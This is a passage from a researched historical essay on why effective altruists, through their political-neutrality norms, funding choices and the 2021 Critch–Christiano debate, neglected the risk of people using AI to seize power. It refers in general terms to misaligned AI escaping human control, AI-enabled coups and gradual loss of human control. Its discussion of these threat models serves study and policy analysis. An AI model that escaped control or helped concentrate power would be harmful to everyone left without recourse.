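The critics had found a real weakness in the movement's preference for measurable results, but that preference does not explain its priorities on AI. Effective altruists funded research on misalignment even though its results could not be measured either, since no one can run a controlled trial of its effect on superintelligence. By 2015 the part of the movement that worried about AI had already stopped insisting on measurement, so a preference for measurement cannot explain why it neglected the danger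 of someone using AI to seize power.

### Man versus nature, man versus man

Scott Alexander answered Srinivasan differently, stressing that he did not speak for the organised movement, whose leaders kept saying they loved systemic change. In Slate Star Codex's *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), he used two terms from school English lessons. He called healing the sick "man versus nature", because everyone wants the sick to get well and only resources are lacking, and raising the minimum wage "man versus man", because many people opposed it and were so far winning.

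In the dialogue that makes up most of the essay, Bob observes that if some effective altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats and others raise $10 million for the Republicans, neither party gains an advantage and the sick lose $20 million in help. He wants a general norm against spending on such fights. The contest formula supports him. Milchtaich and Zahojay show that when two equally matched sides each spend the amount that is best for them, each spends a quarter of what the prize is worth to it and wins half the time, just as if neither had spent anything. If each side valued the other's success half as much as its own, each would spend half as much.

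Alice replies that effective altruists would mostly back the same side, so their donations would not cancel out. Bob asks why they should expect to pick the right side when clever people before them often didn't. In the 1920s, many of the educated, scientifically minded people he would have admired thought the Soviet Union was wonderful. Friedrich Engels took a job he disliked in the family firm so that he could support Karl Marx. Bob thinks this donation was very well targeted and that its consequences included mass murder.

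The second half of the essay is about recruitment. Alexander had seen effective altruists on Facebook mocking anyone who opposed open borders, a policy that only 7% of Americans fully supported. He argued that each such cause the movement adopted would drive away people who might have given to its other causes. A dispute over whether to serve meat at lunch at a recent conference had nearly split the community. He also feared that a political movement would end up as one more think tank.

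Bob counted AI risk as man versus nature, because people who think it silly are happy to let others work on it. This is fair for misalignment, since nobody wants an AI that escapes everyone's control, but not for power concentration, since some people would like to be in control. Under his rule, an effective altruist could work on misalignment but not on power concentration, even if no political party had a view on either.

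Of the arguments for nonpartisanship, this one could most easily have skewed the AI agenda, and it could have done so even if no one found politics distasteful or made a false estimate. But Alexander was thinking of open borders and the minimum wage, and did not discuss who would control AI. He later added a note saying he was no longer sure he agreed with the first half of the essay. Although the distinction was available, there is little evidence from these years that people applied it to AI and power.

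### What an endorsement costs

Effective altruists also argued that an organisation that takes sides loses the trust of half the public. When the norm took hold, this argument rested mostly on common sense. A good experimental test came later, after the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 American adults online in the summer of 2021. Half, chosen at random, read a short summary of *Nature*'s political endorsement, with a screenshot, while the others read about the journal's new page design. All participants then said how much they trusted the journal and could request articles, from *Nature* or other sources, on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants.

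Reading about the endorsement sharply reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*. They rated the journal 0.85 standard deviations lower on how well informed it was, a drop more than twice the size of the gap that already separated them from Biden supporters. About 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with about 37% of those in the comparison group. Biden supporters trusted the journal slightly more or no differently, and hardly anyone changed their mind about the candidates.

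In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (2024), Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin reran Zhang's analysis. They confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence for Zhang's claim that Trump supporters also came to trust scientists in general less. Zhang notes that the experiment measured people's reactions only once, so the effect may have faded. It also showed people the endorsement directly, and most of the public presumably never saw it.

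If a movement wants governments of both parties to listen to it, this result is a strong reason not to endorse candidates, but not a reason to avoid political subjects. Zhang contrasts it with an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which scientists who argued for particular climate policies lost little or no credibility. That suggests a researcher could have written about how to stop an AI-enabled coup without much risk to their credibility, as long as the paper did not tell readers whom to vote for.

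### The forum's rule

The Effective Altruism Forum's moderators wrote the norm down during the 2020 American presidential campaign. They said partisan discussion tends to polarise a public forum, takes up a lot of a community's attention and can lead to emotional arguments. They still allowed posts for or against a candidate, but put them in a "personal blog" category that does not appear on the front page. The same applies to posts that neutrally ask what readers think of a candidate, because the answers would mostly be advocacy, and to posts about policies with only a tenuous connection to the movement's causes, such as a candidate's position on guns.

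Posts on methods for scoring any candidate could stay on the front page, as could posts on policies close to the movement's causes, such as a campaign to raise Canadian foreign aid. The moderators reserved the right to make exceptions. They joked that a post on how to stop the candidate of the "Destroy Human Civilization" party would deserve the front page if that candidate were leading the polls in a nuclear-armed country.

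The joke implies that a dangerous enough candidate would justify partisan posts, but the moderators did not say how they would recognise one. In *When does it make sense to support/oppose political candidates on EA grounds?*, written while Trump was president, a member argued that Trump already met a similar test and claimed that he was almost unique among leaders of major powers in how far he departed from the movement's basic values.

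The rule caused a dispute in 2024. A member posted an argument that one American presidential candidate was much better than the other on five issues: AI governance, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and concern for people abroad. The post urged American readers to vote accordingly. It was popular in its first hour, with a score of 23, but soon disappeared from the front page. Its author guessed that the moderators thought the subject too difficult to discuss rationally, and was troubled that effective altruists would believe this about themselves.

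Several members pointed out that the front page had carried long, bitter arguments about misconduct within the movement, which were no easier to discuss calmly than politics. One replied that moderators should hide those too. Another defended the rule, arguing that nearly all partisan posts would favour the same side, while the movement would have to work with whoever won. A third thought political discussions on the forum had been civil, perhaps because the rule kept them rare. Testing that would have required relaxing the rule, which at least two members suggested trying.

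Another member, commenting on the rule, suggested that the movement might be overlooking an area of policy as important as its established causes, and that the rule might be helping to hide it. For AI and power concentration, this is only partly right. The rule would have kept an essay on AI and dictatorship off the front page only if the essay argued against a particular candidate. But the rule encouraged people to discuss the danger in the abstract, without naming anyone, which made it easier to put off.

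### A membership that leaned one way

Most effective altruists are on the left. In the movement's 2022 survey, 76.6% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left. Of the 2,078 respondents in 2024, 70% leaned left, 11.9% were in the centre, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. Nobody knows how well they represent the whole movement.

Some of the drop on the left came from people who moved towards the centre. The surveyors could follow 228 people who had called themselves left in 2022, and 27% of them chose centre-left two years later. They lost track of 85% of people on the centre-right and 73% of those on the centre-left, but there were only 61 people on the centre-right to begin with.

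The young age of effective altruists explains only a little of the imbalance. About 34% of Americans aged 18 to 29 call themselves liberal and 23% conservative. About 77% of American effective altruists leaned left and 2% leaned right. Education also contributes, but highly educated Americans are far less one-sided than effective altruists. Twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism, which accounts for some of the rest.

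These figures weaken the argument that donations would cancel out. With about sixteen members on the left for each one on the right, nearly all of the movement's money would have gone to one party, as Alice predicted. The figures don't resolve Bob's doubt about whether it would be the better party.

The norm restrained what members did together but did much less to hide what they thought. Without it, posts favouring Democrats would probably have filled the forum at every election. Low also asked organisers who invited party politicians to speak on policy or careers to invite them from more than one party. Members' views were still largely visible, since the movement published its own survey results and its best-known donors openly opposed Trump. If the norm hid anyone's views, they were probably those of the right-leaning minority. One member suspected that this minority kept quiet, which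 made the movement look even further left than it was.

The norm of nonpartisanship did not make the movement politically mixed either. The share of libertarians was lower in 2024 than in the first surveys a decade earlier, though it might have been even lower without the norm.

The *Nature* experiment also suggests that taking sides most damages trust among people who believed an organisation was neutral. Among Trump supporters, those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure there was one. A movement that asks to be trusted as neutral, while seven in ten of its members lean the same way, therefore has more to lose from taking sides than an openly partisan one. This risk applied to later calls from members for the movement to oppose one party, such as *Politics is an EA blindspot*.

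## 2014–2022: the political causes that the same donors did fund

While effective altruists were agreeing not to take sides as a movement, their largest donors were helping to elect prosecutors. Open Philanthropy gave $199.6 million to criminal justice reform between 2013 and 2021, according to Sempere (2022), *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*. By 2022 it had given about $260 million to reduce risks from advanced AI, according to MIT Technology Review. That it spent about three-quarters as much on criminal justice reform as on AI suggests it had no general aversion to politics.

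### How Open Philanthropy chose its political causes

In May 2014, Open Philanthropy was still a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator Karnofsky had co-founded. In *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, Karnofsky assessed more than twenty areas of American policy by importance, tractability and crowdedness, looking for causes that stood out on at least one of the three. He put very little trust in his own calculations of importance and relied heavily on conversations with people who knew policy well.

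Three of the causes on his list were politically charged and went on to receive substantial money:

| Cause | Main attraction in 2014 | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice reform | An unusual chance of change | About $200 million |
| Immigration | Enormous gains for migrants | More than $15 million |
| Housing and zoning | Almost nobody working on it | More than $20 million |

Prison reform attracted the donors partly because the left and right had begun to agree on it. Incarceration was near a record high, crime was falling and state budgets were short, so some conservatives wanted fewer prisoners as long as the public stayed safe. Karnofsky (2014), in *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform*, conceded that some other causes had higher stakes and some were more neglected, but he thought they lacked this "window of opportunity".

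By 2019, the programme's staff guessed that private funders were together spending about $250 million a year on reducing the number of adults behind bars. Open Philanthropy kept funding the field because it thought the money could still achieve a great deal. By the same standard, other people's work on AI and power concentration would not have been enough reason for Open Philanthropy to stay out, unless it also thought that little could be done.

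To check that its grants achieved enough, Open Philanthropy valued each year of imprisonment prevented at $50,000, or $100,000 for a year in a local jail, and wanted at least $100 of benefit for each dollar it spent. A $1 million grant therefore had to prevent 2,000 years of imprisonment at the lower value, and more after staff allowed for the chance of failure and the credit due to others. Staff applied the formula only where they could, since it is hard to estimate how many years of imprisonment a new group of organisers will prevent.

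The head of the programme, Chloe Cockburn, put much of its money into changing how prosecutors behave. She was convinced by the work of the researcher John Pfaff, who attributes most of the growth in American prisons to an increase in the number of prosecutors and to their charging two-thirds of cases as felonies, when they used to charge two-thirds as misdemeanours. Open Philanthropy called mass incarceration "primarily a political problem that will require political solutions". It funded left-leaning community organisers and some conservative work, including a project at the American Conservative Union Foundation.

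The parties had no such truce on immigration. Karnofsky wrote that it was a particularly charged issue and that the obstacles to change might be extremely strong. *Labor Mobility*, an early Coefficient Giving investigation, calls the issue controversial and says that the organization had not researched it thoroughly. But academics had estimated that enough extra migration could create value equal to about half of world GDP. Karnofsky also noticed that many groups fought over how to treat immigrants who were already in the country illegally, but he could find no other philanthropist funding migration as a way out of poverty, and he pursued that neglected question.

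One of Open Philanthropy's first immigration policy grants went to the Niskanen Center, a new libertarian think tank. Open Philanthropy had found very few organisations that argued for letting more people, including less skilled workers, move to rich countries. GiveWell's *Niskanen Immigration Policy Grant* gives the sum as $360,000 over two years, and Open Philanthropy's *Niskanen Center* lists another $400,000 in January 2018. The programme had made 25 grants by the time of Open Philanthropy's overview, *Immigration Policy*. Scott Alexander had used open borders as his example of a cause that would drive people out of the movement, and the movement's main funder was paying for a milder version of it.

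Open Philanthropy was drawn to housing policy because few others were working on it. Developers lobbied for their own buildings, but almost nobody argued that cities should allow more building in general. Staff recommended $275,000 for Greater Greater Washington, a local policy blog with a budget of under $25,000 a year, so that it could hire three people. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder who would have considered a sizable donation. Open Philanthropy's *California YIMBY* reports a $2 million grant in April 2019 to the much bigger group of that name. YIMBY stands for "yes in my back yard", the slogan of people who want looser zoning. Open Philanthropy's *Land Use Reform* counts 44 grants in all. California, Seattle and Washington state have since loosened some of their housing rules, and Coefficient Giving says its grantees contributed to this.

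Open Philanthropy also changed its mind about what was too political. Karnofsky had expected issues such as the minimum wage and paid leave to be too crowded and polarised for the organisation. After looking more closely, he reported in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (Karnofsky 2015) that he saw a fair number of openings in states and cities that other funders were missing. He had also given $850,000 to Fed Up, a campaign on Federal Reserve policy. He added that the organisation's priorities did not fit progressivism, libertarianism or conservatism, and that he would like to strengthen the network of people who shared those priorities.

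### Whose money paid for elections

Open Philanthropy divided its giving among several legal entities, only some of which were barred, as charities, from campaigning in elections. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* describes a research charity, a company that employed most of the staff who recommended grants, and an "action fund" with more freedom to lobby. Most grants came from a fund that Moskovitz and Tuna supported. When a gift was meant to influence an election, the staff recommended that Tuna make it herself.

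According to Open Philanthropy's *Real Justice PAC*, staff recommended in May 2018 that a donor give $350,000 to a political committee backing reform-minded prosecutors and sheriffs. Open Philanthropy also recommended $200,000 for a committee run by the civil rights group Color of Change, to turn out voters in district attorney elections, and $80,000 to help elect a reformer in Los Angeles, the county that locks up the most people. It recommended another $250,000 for the group behind Proposition 47, a 2014 California ballot measure that reduced several minor felonies to misdemeanours.

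The fifth gift, of $117,300, went to the New York branch of the Working Families Party. Open Philanthropy specified that the party should spend it on criminal justice, including the election of prosecutors, and not on its other priorities.

These five gifts total just under $1 million, a tiny share of the programme. Nobody hid them, which matters for the taboo explanation. The staff who investigated ordinary grants also investigated these gifts, and the organisation published the recommendations and amounts on its own website. Keeping Tuna's money separate from the foundation's satisfied charity law but did little to protect Open Philanthropy's reputation, because anyone could see that its staff had advised her.

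In November 2021 Open Philanthropy turned its criminal justice reform programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, and promised it about $50 million over three and a half years. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* explains that GiveWell's recommended charities, which work mostly in poor countries, could do more good per dollar than programmes for citizens of rich ones. Crime had become a contentious subject by then, and one commenter under the announcement blamed the programme for rising crime and suspected that Moskovitz and Tuna wanted Cockburn to take the blame in future.

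The commenter may have been partly right about the motive, but Open Philanthropy had published the same argument about cost-effectiveness in 2019. A donor eager to get away from the subject would also have had little reason to fund another three and a half years of work on it.

### The 2016 donations

Moskovitz and Tuna made their first large political gifts in September 2016, when they pledged $20 million to defeat Donald Trump and help other Democrats. Bykowicz (2016), in *Facebook co-founder promises to pledge $20 million to defeat Trump*, reported that Moskovitz had previously made only one federal contribution, of $5,200. Fortune (2016) cited an estimate that the pledge would make him the third-biggest donor of the election.

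A quarter of the money went to the League of Conservation Voters' election fund and another quarter to For Our Future, a committee that labour unions and the hedge fund billionaire Tom Steyer had set up to get people to vote. The couple divided the rest among Hillary Clinton's campaign, Democrats running for Congress, activist committees and some nonpartisan efforts to register voters.

Moskovitz explained the decision in an online essay, "Compelled to Act". Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the couple had stayed out of campaigns until then because they were independent thinkers who respected "candidates and positions from both sides of the aisle". He thought this election would decide whether the country turned towards tribalism or greater tolerance, and he wanted Republicans to learn that a campaign built on fear would make people act against them. He also admitted reservations about anyone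 using large sums to influence elections.

He did not argue that the election was neglected, and it was about as crowded as any race in the world. Fortune put Clinton's fundraising at more than $435 million and Trump's at $160 million. If the contest formula had held, another $20 million would have raised Clinton's chance of winning from 73.1% to 74.0%. The gift would still have been worth making if her victory was worth more than about $2.3 billion to the world, and someone who feared what Trump would do could easily have believed that.

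Trump won, which is a reason to distrust the formula. But Moskovitz later regretted getting involved so late, and the couple spent more than $50 million to help elect Joe Biden in 2020.

In 2016 the couple endorsed Clinton and made their gifts personally, not through Good Ventures. Still, Moskovitz opened his essay with their commitment to doing the most good they could with what they had, the principle behind their philanthropy. He evidently did not think that effective altruists had to be politically neutral as private individuals.

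### Carrick Flynn's campaign

The movement came closest to running a candidate of its own in 2022, when Carrick Flynn entered the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks. A political committee set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, spent $11 million supporting him. Flynn promised economic growth and better preparation for pandemics and other disasters, while the front-runner promised better protection for workers and stronger gun laws.

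Flynn had grown up in Oregon but had voted in only two of the previous thirty elections, and few people there had heard of him before his expensive television advertisements ran. Some suspected he was working for the cryptocurrency industry. One voter called him "Mr. Creepy Funds" in a local newspaper, and another thought he was a Russian bot. He lost to Andrea Salinas, a Democrat with more political experience.

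Hanson's warning about sideways proposals may explain part of the suspicion, since Oregon's voters did not associate preparing for pandemics with any political side. But the money explains it at least as well. The contest formula fails when voters treat the spending itself as a reason to vote against a candidate. A better-known local candidate with a tenth of the money might have done better on the same platform.

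Effective altruists could learn from this race that a donor's name can damage a cause, but a single race was too little evidence to tell them whether elections were worth their time. Association with Bankman-Fried became much more damaging when his exchange, FTX, collapsed later that year.

### Why not AI and power?

These cases show that the largest donors did not refuse all political causes. They are weaker evidence about ordinary members, who could still have avoided such subjects on the Forum and LessWrong. Open Philanthropy did not need those members to become comfortable with prison politics, because it could hire Cockburn, who already knew the field, whereas in 2014 there were no experienced specialists in AI-enabled coups to hire.

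The politically charged work that these donors funded usually had at least one of three advantages. It offered a specific change to campaign for, it appealed to people in both parties, or the donors could pay for it personally. Housing reform had a clear proposal, prison reform had conservative allies, and the 2016 gifts came from the couple themselves. Immigration had little bipartisan support and poor prospects in Congress, but it got money because the stakes were huge and Open Philanthropy had found a neglected part of the problem.

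The danger that AI would concentrate power was at least as large as anything on Karnofsky's list, and nearly everyone in both parties would have said they opposed a dictatorship. A foundation could have paid for research on the danger without breaking the rule on elections. But the subject lacked a proposal, since in 2014 nobody had a bill to limit who could command an army of AI systems, and no such army existed.

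That is a good reason not to have funded a campaign but a poor one not to have funded research, because misalignment had no ready solution either. Open Philanthropy also treated the shortage of people and ideas in housing as an opportunity.

Karnofsky did consider several related subjects in 2014. He called the poor functioning of American democracy one of the world's most pressing issues, but left it to the Hewlett Foundation, a large charitable funder that was about to take it up. He doubted that reforms would help much, because earlier ones had not clearly done more good than harm. He knew of few groups pressing for less military spending or fewer wars, but his intuition was that a donor could achieve little there.

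He gave these reasons before ranking the causes, and they concern tractability and crowdedness, as the estimate explanation predicts. Distaste for politics does not seem to have influenced him, since he was about to fund prosecutors' elections and immigration reform and had little reason to give a false estimate.

But none of these judgements was about AI. Karnofsky put global catastrophic risks in a separate category that he planned to return to, and wrote that he had not yet found a policy change that was clearly important for the worst of them, apart from climate change. A president who uses AI to stay in power is both a problem of American government and a catastrophic risk, so people working on either category could easily have left it to those working on the other.

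By 2022 the movement's own lists of dangers included the possibility that authoritarians might use surveillance and AI to lock in their ideology for all time. MacAskill warned of this in *What We Owe the Future*, and MIT Technology Review reports that Bankman-Fried had created his FTX Future Fund to guard against threats of this kind. The fund's areas of interest included AI and the governance of space. Few people were yet asking which laws or technical safeguards would stop someone from seizing power with AI.

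The record is therefore better explained by oversight than by refusal. Karnofsky had found the neglected question within immigration by looking past the public argument about it. He did not look for one within surveillance, although Edward Snowden had recently revealed how much information American agencies were collecting. Based on his general perceptions, he expected the area to be crowded and the stakes to be lower than in prison reform. His first impression of the minimum wage had been similar, and it turned out to be wrong.

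## 2021: Andrew Critch's charge of a blind spot, and Paul Christiano's reply

Karnofsky seems simply to have overlooked the question of AI and power in 2014. In 2021, Andrew Critch argued that the rationalist and effective altruist communities habitually overlooked questions of power, partly because of their attitude to politics. Critch, a mathematician, had worked within these communities as a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught rationalist methods of reasoning, and as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who ran the Alignment Research Center, disagreed with him at length in the comments.

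### What Critch thought people were missing

In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, Critch focuses mainly on what he calls "multi/multi" dynamics, in which several AI systems act for several people or organisations that want different things. For example, two rival companies might let their AI systems negotiate contracts, or two navies might let theirs steer warships through the same strait. Early alignment researchers had concentrated on the simpler case of a single AI serving a single user.

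Critch had been arguing for more work on this for some time. He found it much harder to persuade people around LessWrong than to persuade AI researchers who cared about ethics but had not joined either community. He worried that LessWrong readers would conclude that, because they reasoned so carefully, their lack of interest showed that the subject was unimportant and that the outsiders who cared about it were reasoning badly. More than one reader had told him so in private.

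The taboo explanation predicts this difference between insiders and outsiders, so Critch's experience supports it. But his experience is one man's impression of his own conversations, and the difference could have arisen without a taboo. People around LessWrong had already accepted that misaligned AI might kill everyone, so anyone who wanted them to work on something else had to compete with that concern.

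### Five causes

Critch labelled each part of his post with the kind of evidence behind it:

| Proposed cause | Critch's label | His evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Influential rationalists avoided the subject on purpose | Based on "somewhat-publicly verifiable" facts | His own silence and Yudkowsky's recollection |
| People learned to resist questions about whose values an AI would serve | Personal experience, probably shared by many readers | Conversations in graduate school and since |
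| People were averse to politics | Observation and speculation, plus personal experience | Citations of the 2007 post and remarks by five acquaintances |
| Early research assumed one AI and one user | Fact, with speculation about its influence | A research agenda from 2015 |
| People ignore problems that have no visible solution | Personal experience and reflection | How people used to react to alignment |

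Critch thought the deliberate silence about who would control AI no longer served its purpose. He argued that avoiding the subject on LessWrong would not make OpenAI merge with its rival DeepMind, or make the American and Chinese governments take back what they had said about the importance of AI. One commenter thought Critch was too lenient toward the community, writing that it had been "blindingly obvious in 1995" that competition would shape how AI turned out, and that hiding from this was a dangerous mistake.

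Critch's learned resistance came from conversations he had mostly between 2010 and 2013. When he told other graduate students that AI might threaten humanity's existence, they would ask who got to decide how safe it should be, or whose values a safe AI would serve. They almost never suggested how the parties might cooperate to reduce the danger, so he came to hear these questions as a way of changing the subject. By 2015 he had begun to think that conflicts between parties would affect the danger, even at a technical level. When he said so to people who worried about AI, he often felt that they reacted as he once had to the graduate students.

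This is a convincing account of how sensible people can stop listening to an argument. Someone who has heard a bad version of it twenty times may not notice a good one. This process has little to do with party politics, and it could have happened in a community that had never heard of "Politics is the Mind-Killer".

Critch begins his case against that essay by counting 32 posts that cite it and had each scored at least 32 points of karma, LessWrong's measure of readers' approval. He is concerned with the essay's effect on readers rather than what Yudkowsky meant. He argues that readers who avoid politics because they doubt they can stay sane about it get no practice at thinking or talking about it clearly, which could make them worse at it. The community might then attract mainly people who dislike politics or find it hard. At least five people whose intellects he respected had told him they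 found it difficult to think about topics on which their friends or co-workers disagreed with them.

The citation count shows that the essay was well known, but a citation can be a criticism. Critch himself mentions a post on whether the slogan had itself been a mind-killer. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the last step of his argument. If the community attracted people who already disliked politics, they might have embraced the essay because it suited them, and would have avoided politics even without it.

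Critch's point about early research is easier to check. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a research agenda on aligning a single AI with a single "principal", meaning the person or group it acts for. Critch doesn't object to this, since mathematicians learn to start with the simplest nontrivial example. He speculates that the institute's friends then defended this framing too hard because critics were dismissing the whole subject. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, was comparing worries about superhuman AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. While people were denying that an AI could be misaligned at all, the problem that humans would also disagree about how to use an aligned one seemed less urgent to raise.

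This framing matters for power concentration in a way that Critch does not spell out. An AI that faithfully serves a single principal is what a would-be dictator needs, and a researcher who takes the principal as given never has to ask who it is.

Critch also credited the institute's circle with two works that pushed the other way: Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, about why groups get stuck with bad outcomes, and a technical 2015 paper on agents that reason about one another. He thought the paper probably had little influence, and a commenter said they had not seen anyone mention its main idea in years.

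The last cause is a habit of dismissing problems when no one can yet describe a solution. Critch had seen this happen to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For years people had asked it what a solution to alignment would look like, and when it had none to show, they decided that alignment was not a real problem. He thought research on cooperation between AI systems was now in the same position, though *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) had begun to identify questions that people could work on.

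This fits how Open Philanthropy chose its political causes, several of which offered a specific change to campaign for. But the habit is strange among alignment researchers, who had devoted their careers to a problem without a solution. If they could resist it for misalignment but not for conflicts between people, something else must have made the difference.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano objected that Critch had conflated two activities. One is studying how rival parties and their AI systems might bargain, fight or cooperate, and how that affects everyone's chances of achieving the goals they all share. The other is working out who should have more power and trying to shift the balance accordingly. He thought people who worked on alignment did a great deal of the first and little of the second.

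He roughly estimated that fewer than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine learning conference, were about situations with many AI systems. In the effective altruist and rationalist communities he put the share at 10–20%, and said he would be surprised if any fair way of counting brought it below 10%. He counted work on game theory between AI systems, alignment schemes with more than one principal, and AI designs that could reassure a rival organisation or make bargaining less likely to break down. He thought the communities were also nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment. They had these interests even though they commonly believed that a single project would dominate when it mattered most, a belief he mostly did not share.

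These figures are evidence about a slightly different claim from the one Critch made. He had compared LessWrong readers with AI researchers who cared about ethics, but most papers at a machine learning conference are about making systems work better. The fair comparison would be with outsiders who also thought about AI's long-term effects, and neither man had figures for them. The two percentages are also weak evidence about neglectedness, since 2% of a huge field can be more work than 20% of a tiny one.

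Christiano agreed that the communities spent less time on arguments about the balance of power, and wrote that on his own part "this is an explicit decision." He preferred work from which everybody gains, above all work that makes AI less likely to leave nobody with what they want. He knew this view was unpopular among other AI researchers with moral concerns.

He also disputed Critch's account of the resistance. In his experience, people used "Politics is the Mind-Killer" to stop others from doing politics, and seldom to stop them from thinking about politics as something that might destroy the world. Most alignment researchers would quickly agree that rivalry between parties could prevent anyone from building a safe AI, and they often made the argument themselves. They resisted when the person asking "who?" seemed eager to start fighting.

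### Where the two men still disagreed

Critch replied that the distinction did not affect his main claim, because he saw weaknesses on both sides of it. He divided the subject into three steps: understanding how power works, judging what to do about it, and doing it. He was more confident that the community was weak at all three than he was in any explanation of why.

Critch did offer a new explanation, though. He thought many people in the community were very afraid of being manipulated. In his account, when they saw someone act to shift power, they felt manipulated and reacted with fear, disgust or anger. They learned to avoid such behaviour, and then to avoid even thinking about power. Critch thought the fear also did some good, because it made people care more about reasoning well, which helped them understand power. He wanted them to keep their commitment to reasoning and become less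 easily alarmed. He exempted Christiano, because he knew Christiano thought about bargaining, and encouraged readers to work for him.

Critch also accepted that the community thought about these questions more than the average AI researcher did. But he now compared it with "the forces that will actually shape the future", by which he meant the most skilled people who go around shifting the balance of power. He said the community fell short of these people and mostly looked down on their skills.

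This change weakens his case. Almost any group of researchers would compare badly with the world's most skilled political operators, including groups that had no norm against politics. To show that a norm is responsible, you need to compare the community with similar people who lack it. Critch's original comparison did that, though informally, and he would have done better to keep it.

Christiano answered Critch's evidence item by item. He argued that the essay on politics, the fear of manipulation and the difficulty of thinking about topics on which friends disagree would all explain why people avoid trying to shift power, but not obviously why they would avoid studying conflict. He granted that people who dislike doing something may also dislike talking about it, but thought Critch had not shown that this had happened.

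Christiano seems to have misread Yudkowsky's recollection as a complaint only about Elon Musk acting to change which group would have power. Yudkowsky did blame Musk, but he also complained about people who merely asked whom a friendly AI would be friendly to. So at least one influential person in the early years discouraged the question, which is the link Christiano said was missing.

Christiano cared about the distinction because of what he had seen outside the community. He estimated that efforts to shift power derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as the study of conflict did. Academics and companies, he thought, were finding it harder to resist pressure to turn every such conversation into an argument about who should be in charge. He was happy for others to have that argument, but he wanted to protect the project of getting better at alignment, which might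 need a lot of investment.

Critch and Christiano agreed that people working on alignment put little effort into the balance of power. Christiano, a leading researcher at the time, gave the priority explanation for this, though he spoke only for himself and gave no probabilities. He had considered the subject and set it aside, so he did not have a blind spot, but we can't tell from his example how many others had considered it.

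Christiano's reason also fits power concentration poorly. Looking for ways to stop any company or president from seizing power protects nearly everybody, so by his own standard almost everyone gains from it. This differs from helping one company beat another to superhuman AI, which is an attempt to shift power that an altruist might understandably avoid. But preventing seizures of power still involves thinking about how actions shift the balance of power, so people who used his distinction as a rule of thumb could have dropped this work along with other work on power.

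### Other explanations in the comments

One commenter traced the problem to temperament, using a distinction that Scott Alexander popularised in 2018. According to the EA Forum's *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory*, mistake theorists treat politics as a problem to solve, and conflict theorists treat it as a war to win. The commenter thought that rationalists and effective altruists leaned heavily towards mistake theory, partly as an emotional defence. People who want to settle everything by discussion have a motive to believe that power matters little, because otherwise some disputes will end in a fight however well they argue.

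Another reader found this surprising, because the community's best-known story, in which an immensely powerful AI turns the world into paperclips, is about a huge imbalance of power. This is a fair objection to the idea that rationalists could not think about power at all. But everyone is on the same side against the paperclip AI, so the story lets people think about domination without naming a human opponent.

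Several people gave more ordinary explanations, which are harder to dismiss. One knew power dynamics were important but had chosen to specialise in aligning an AI with a single entity, leaving the rest to others such as the governance researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Another thought both problems were very important and far from solved, but had "nothing intelligent to say" about how people would deploy AI in a competitive world. A third was excited about research on cooperation but unsure whether it would do more good than alignment research. This person said they disagreed with Critch about particular arguments, and doubted that a general aversion to political thinking explained the disagreement.

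Specialisation is a good reason for one person to leave a subject alone, but not for a whole field, because too few people may be left to work on it. The commenters who gave this reason named one group at one university.

Another suggestion was that fewer people do research on many parties because it is harder. Its author pointed to game theory, where researchers have written far more about the prisoner's dilemma than about the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, while in the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag together but alone each can be sure only of a hare. The example is weak because both games normally have two players. The suggestion is still sound, and Christiano's figures support it. If the subject is hard, researchers with no norm against politics should neglect it too, and at NeurIPS they apparently did.

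The same commenter largely shared Critch's impression of a bias against politics, but noted that posts about voting theory were popular on LessWrong. Voting is a political subject, and readers evidently enjoyed it when it was treated mathematically. This suggests that they objected more to the style of political argument than to its subject, and that a formal analysis of how a president could use AI to stay in power might have found readers too.

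Two comments support Critch's charge better than anything in his post. In one, a reader who thought his argument decent warned that the phrase "power dynamics" would "correctly cause a bunch of people to dismiss it", and advised him to write "bargaining dynamics" instead. The reader objected that "power" is too vague to explain how anything works, but an audience that rejects an argument for using the word has something close to the problem Critch described.

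A second reader replied that power is hard to model because it is circular. One person has power because others obey, and they obey partly because that person has power, so a rumour can cause a stampede. A third thought that the economist Thomas Schelling had already explained such things well. This exchange is closer to describing how a coup works than anything Critch or Christiano wrote. Soldiers who expect their comrades to refuse an order will often refuse it too, but whoever commands AI soldiers built to obey would not have to wonder whether they would follow orders.

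In the other helpful comment, a reader reported searching LessWrong for "confidence-building measures", the diplomats' term for steps rivals take to reassure one another. One example is the 1972 agreement on how American and Soviet warships behave when they meet at sea. There were five mentions. Two were the reader's own, two were incidental, and one was a summary of a paper on military AI. Members may have discussed the idea under other names, but the reader at least checked for the missing topic, whereas Critch had counted citations of the essay he blamed.

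### Many parties or one ruler

Critch's subject overlaps with power concentration but is not the same. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, which is almost the opposite of a dictatorship. In March 2021, Critch published a post on how such a world might go wrong, and that remained his main fear. In 2024, he estimated about a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first highly capable AI systems and die out as a result. He added another 50% for a slower process in which nobody has to seize power, because people cede control to AI as it automates one industry after another, until the economy no longer needs them.

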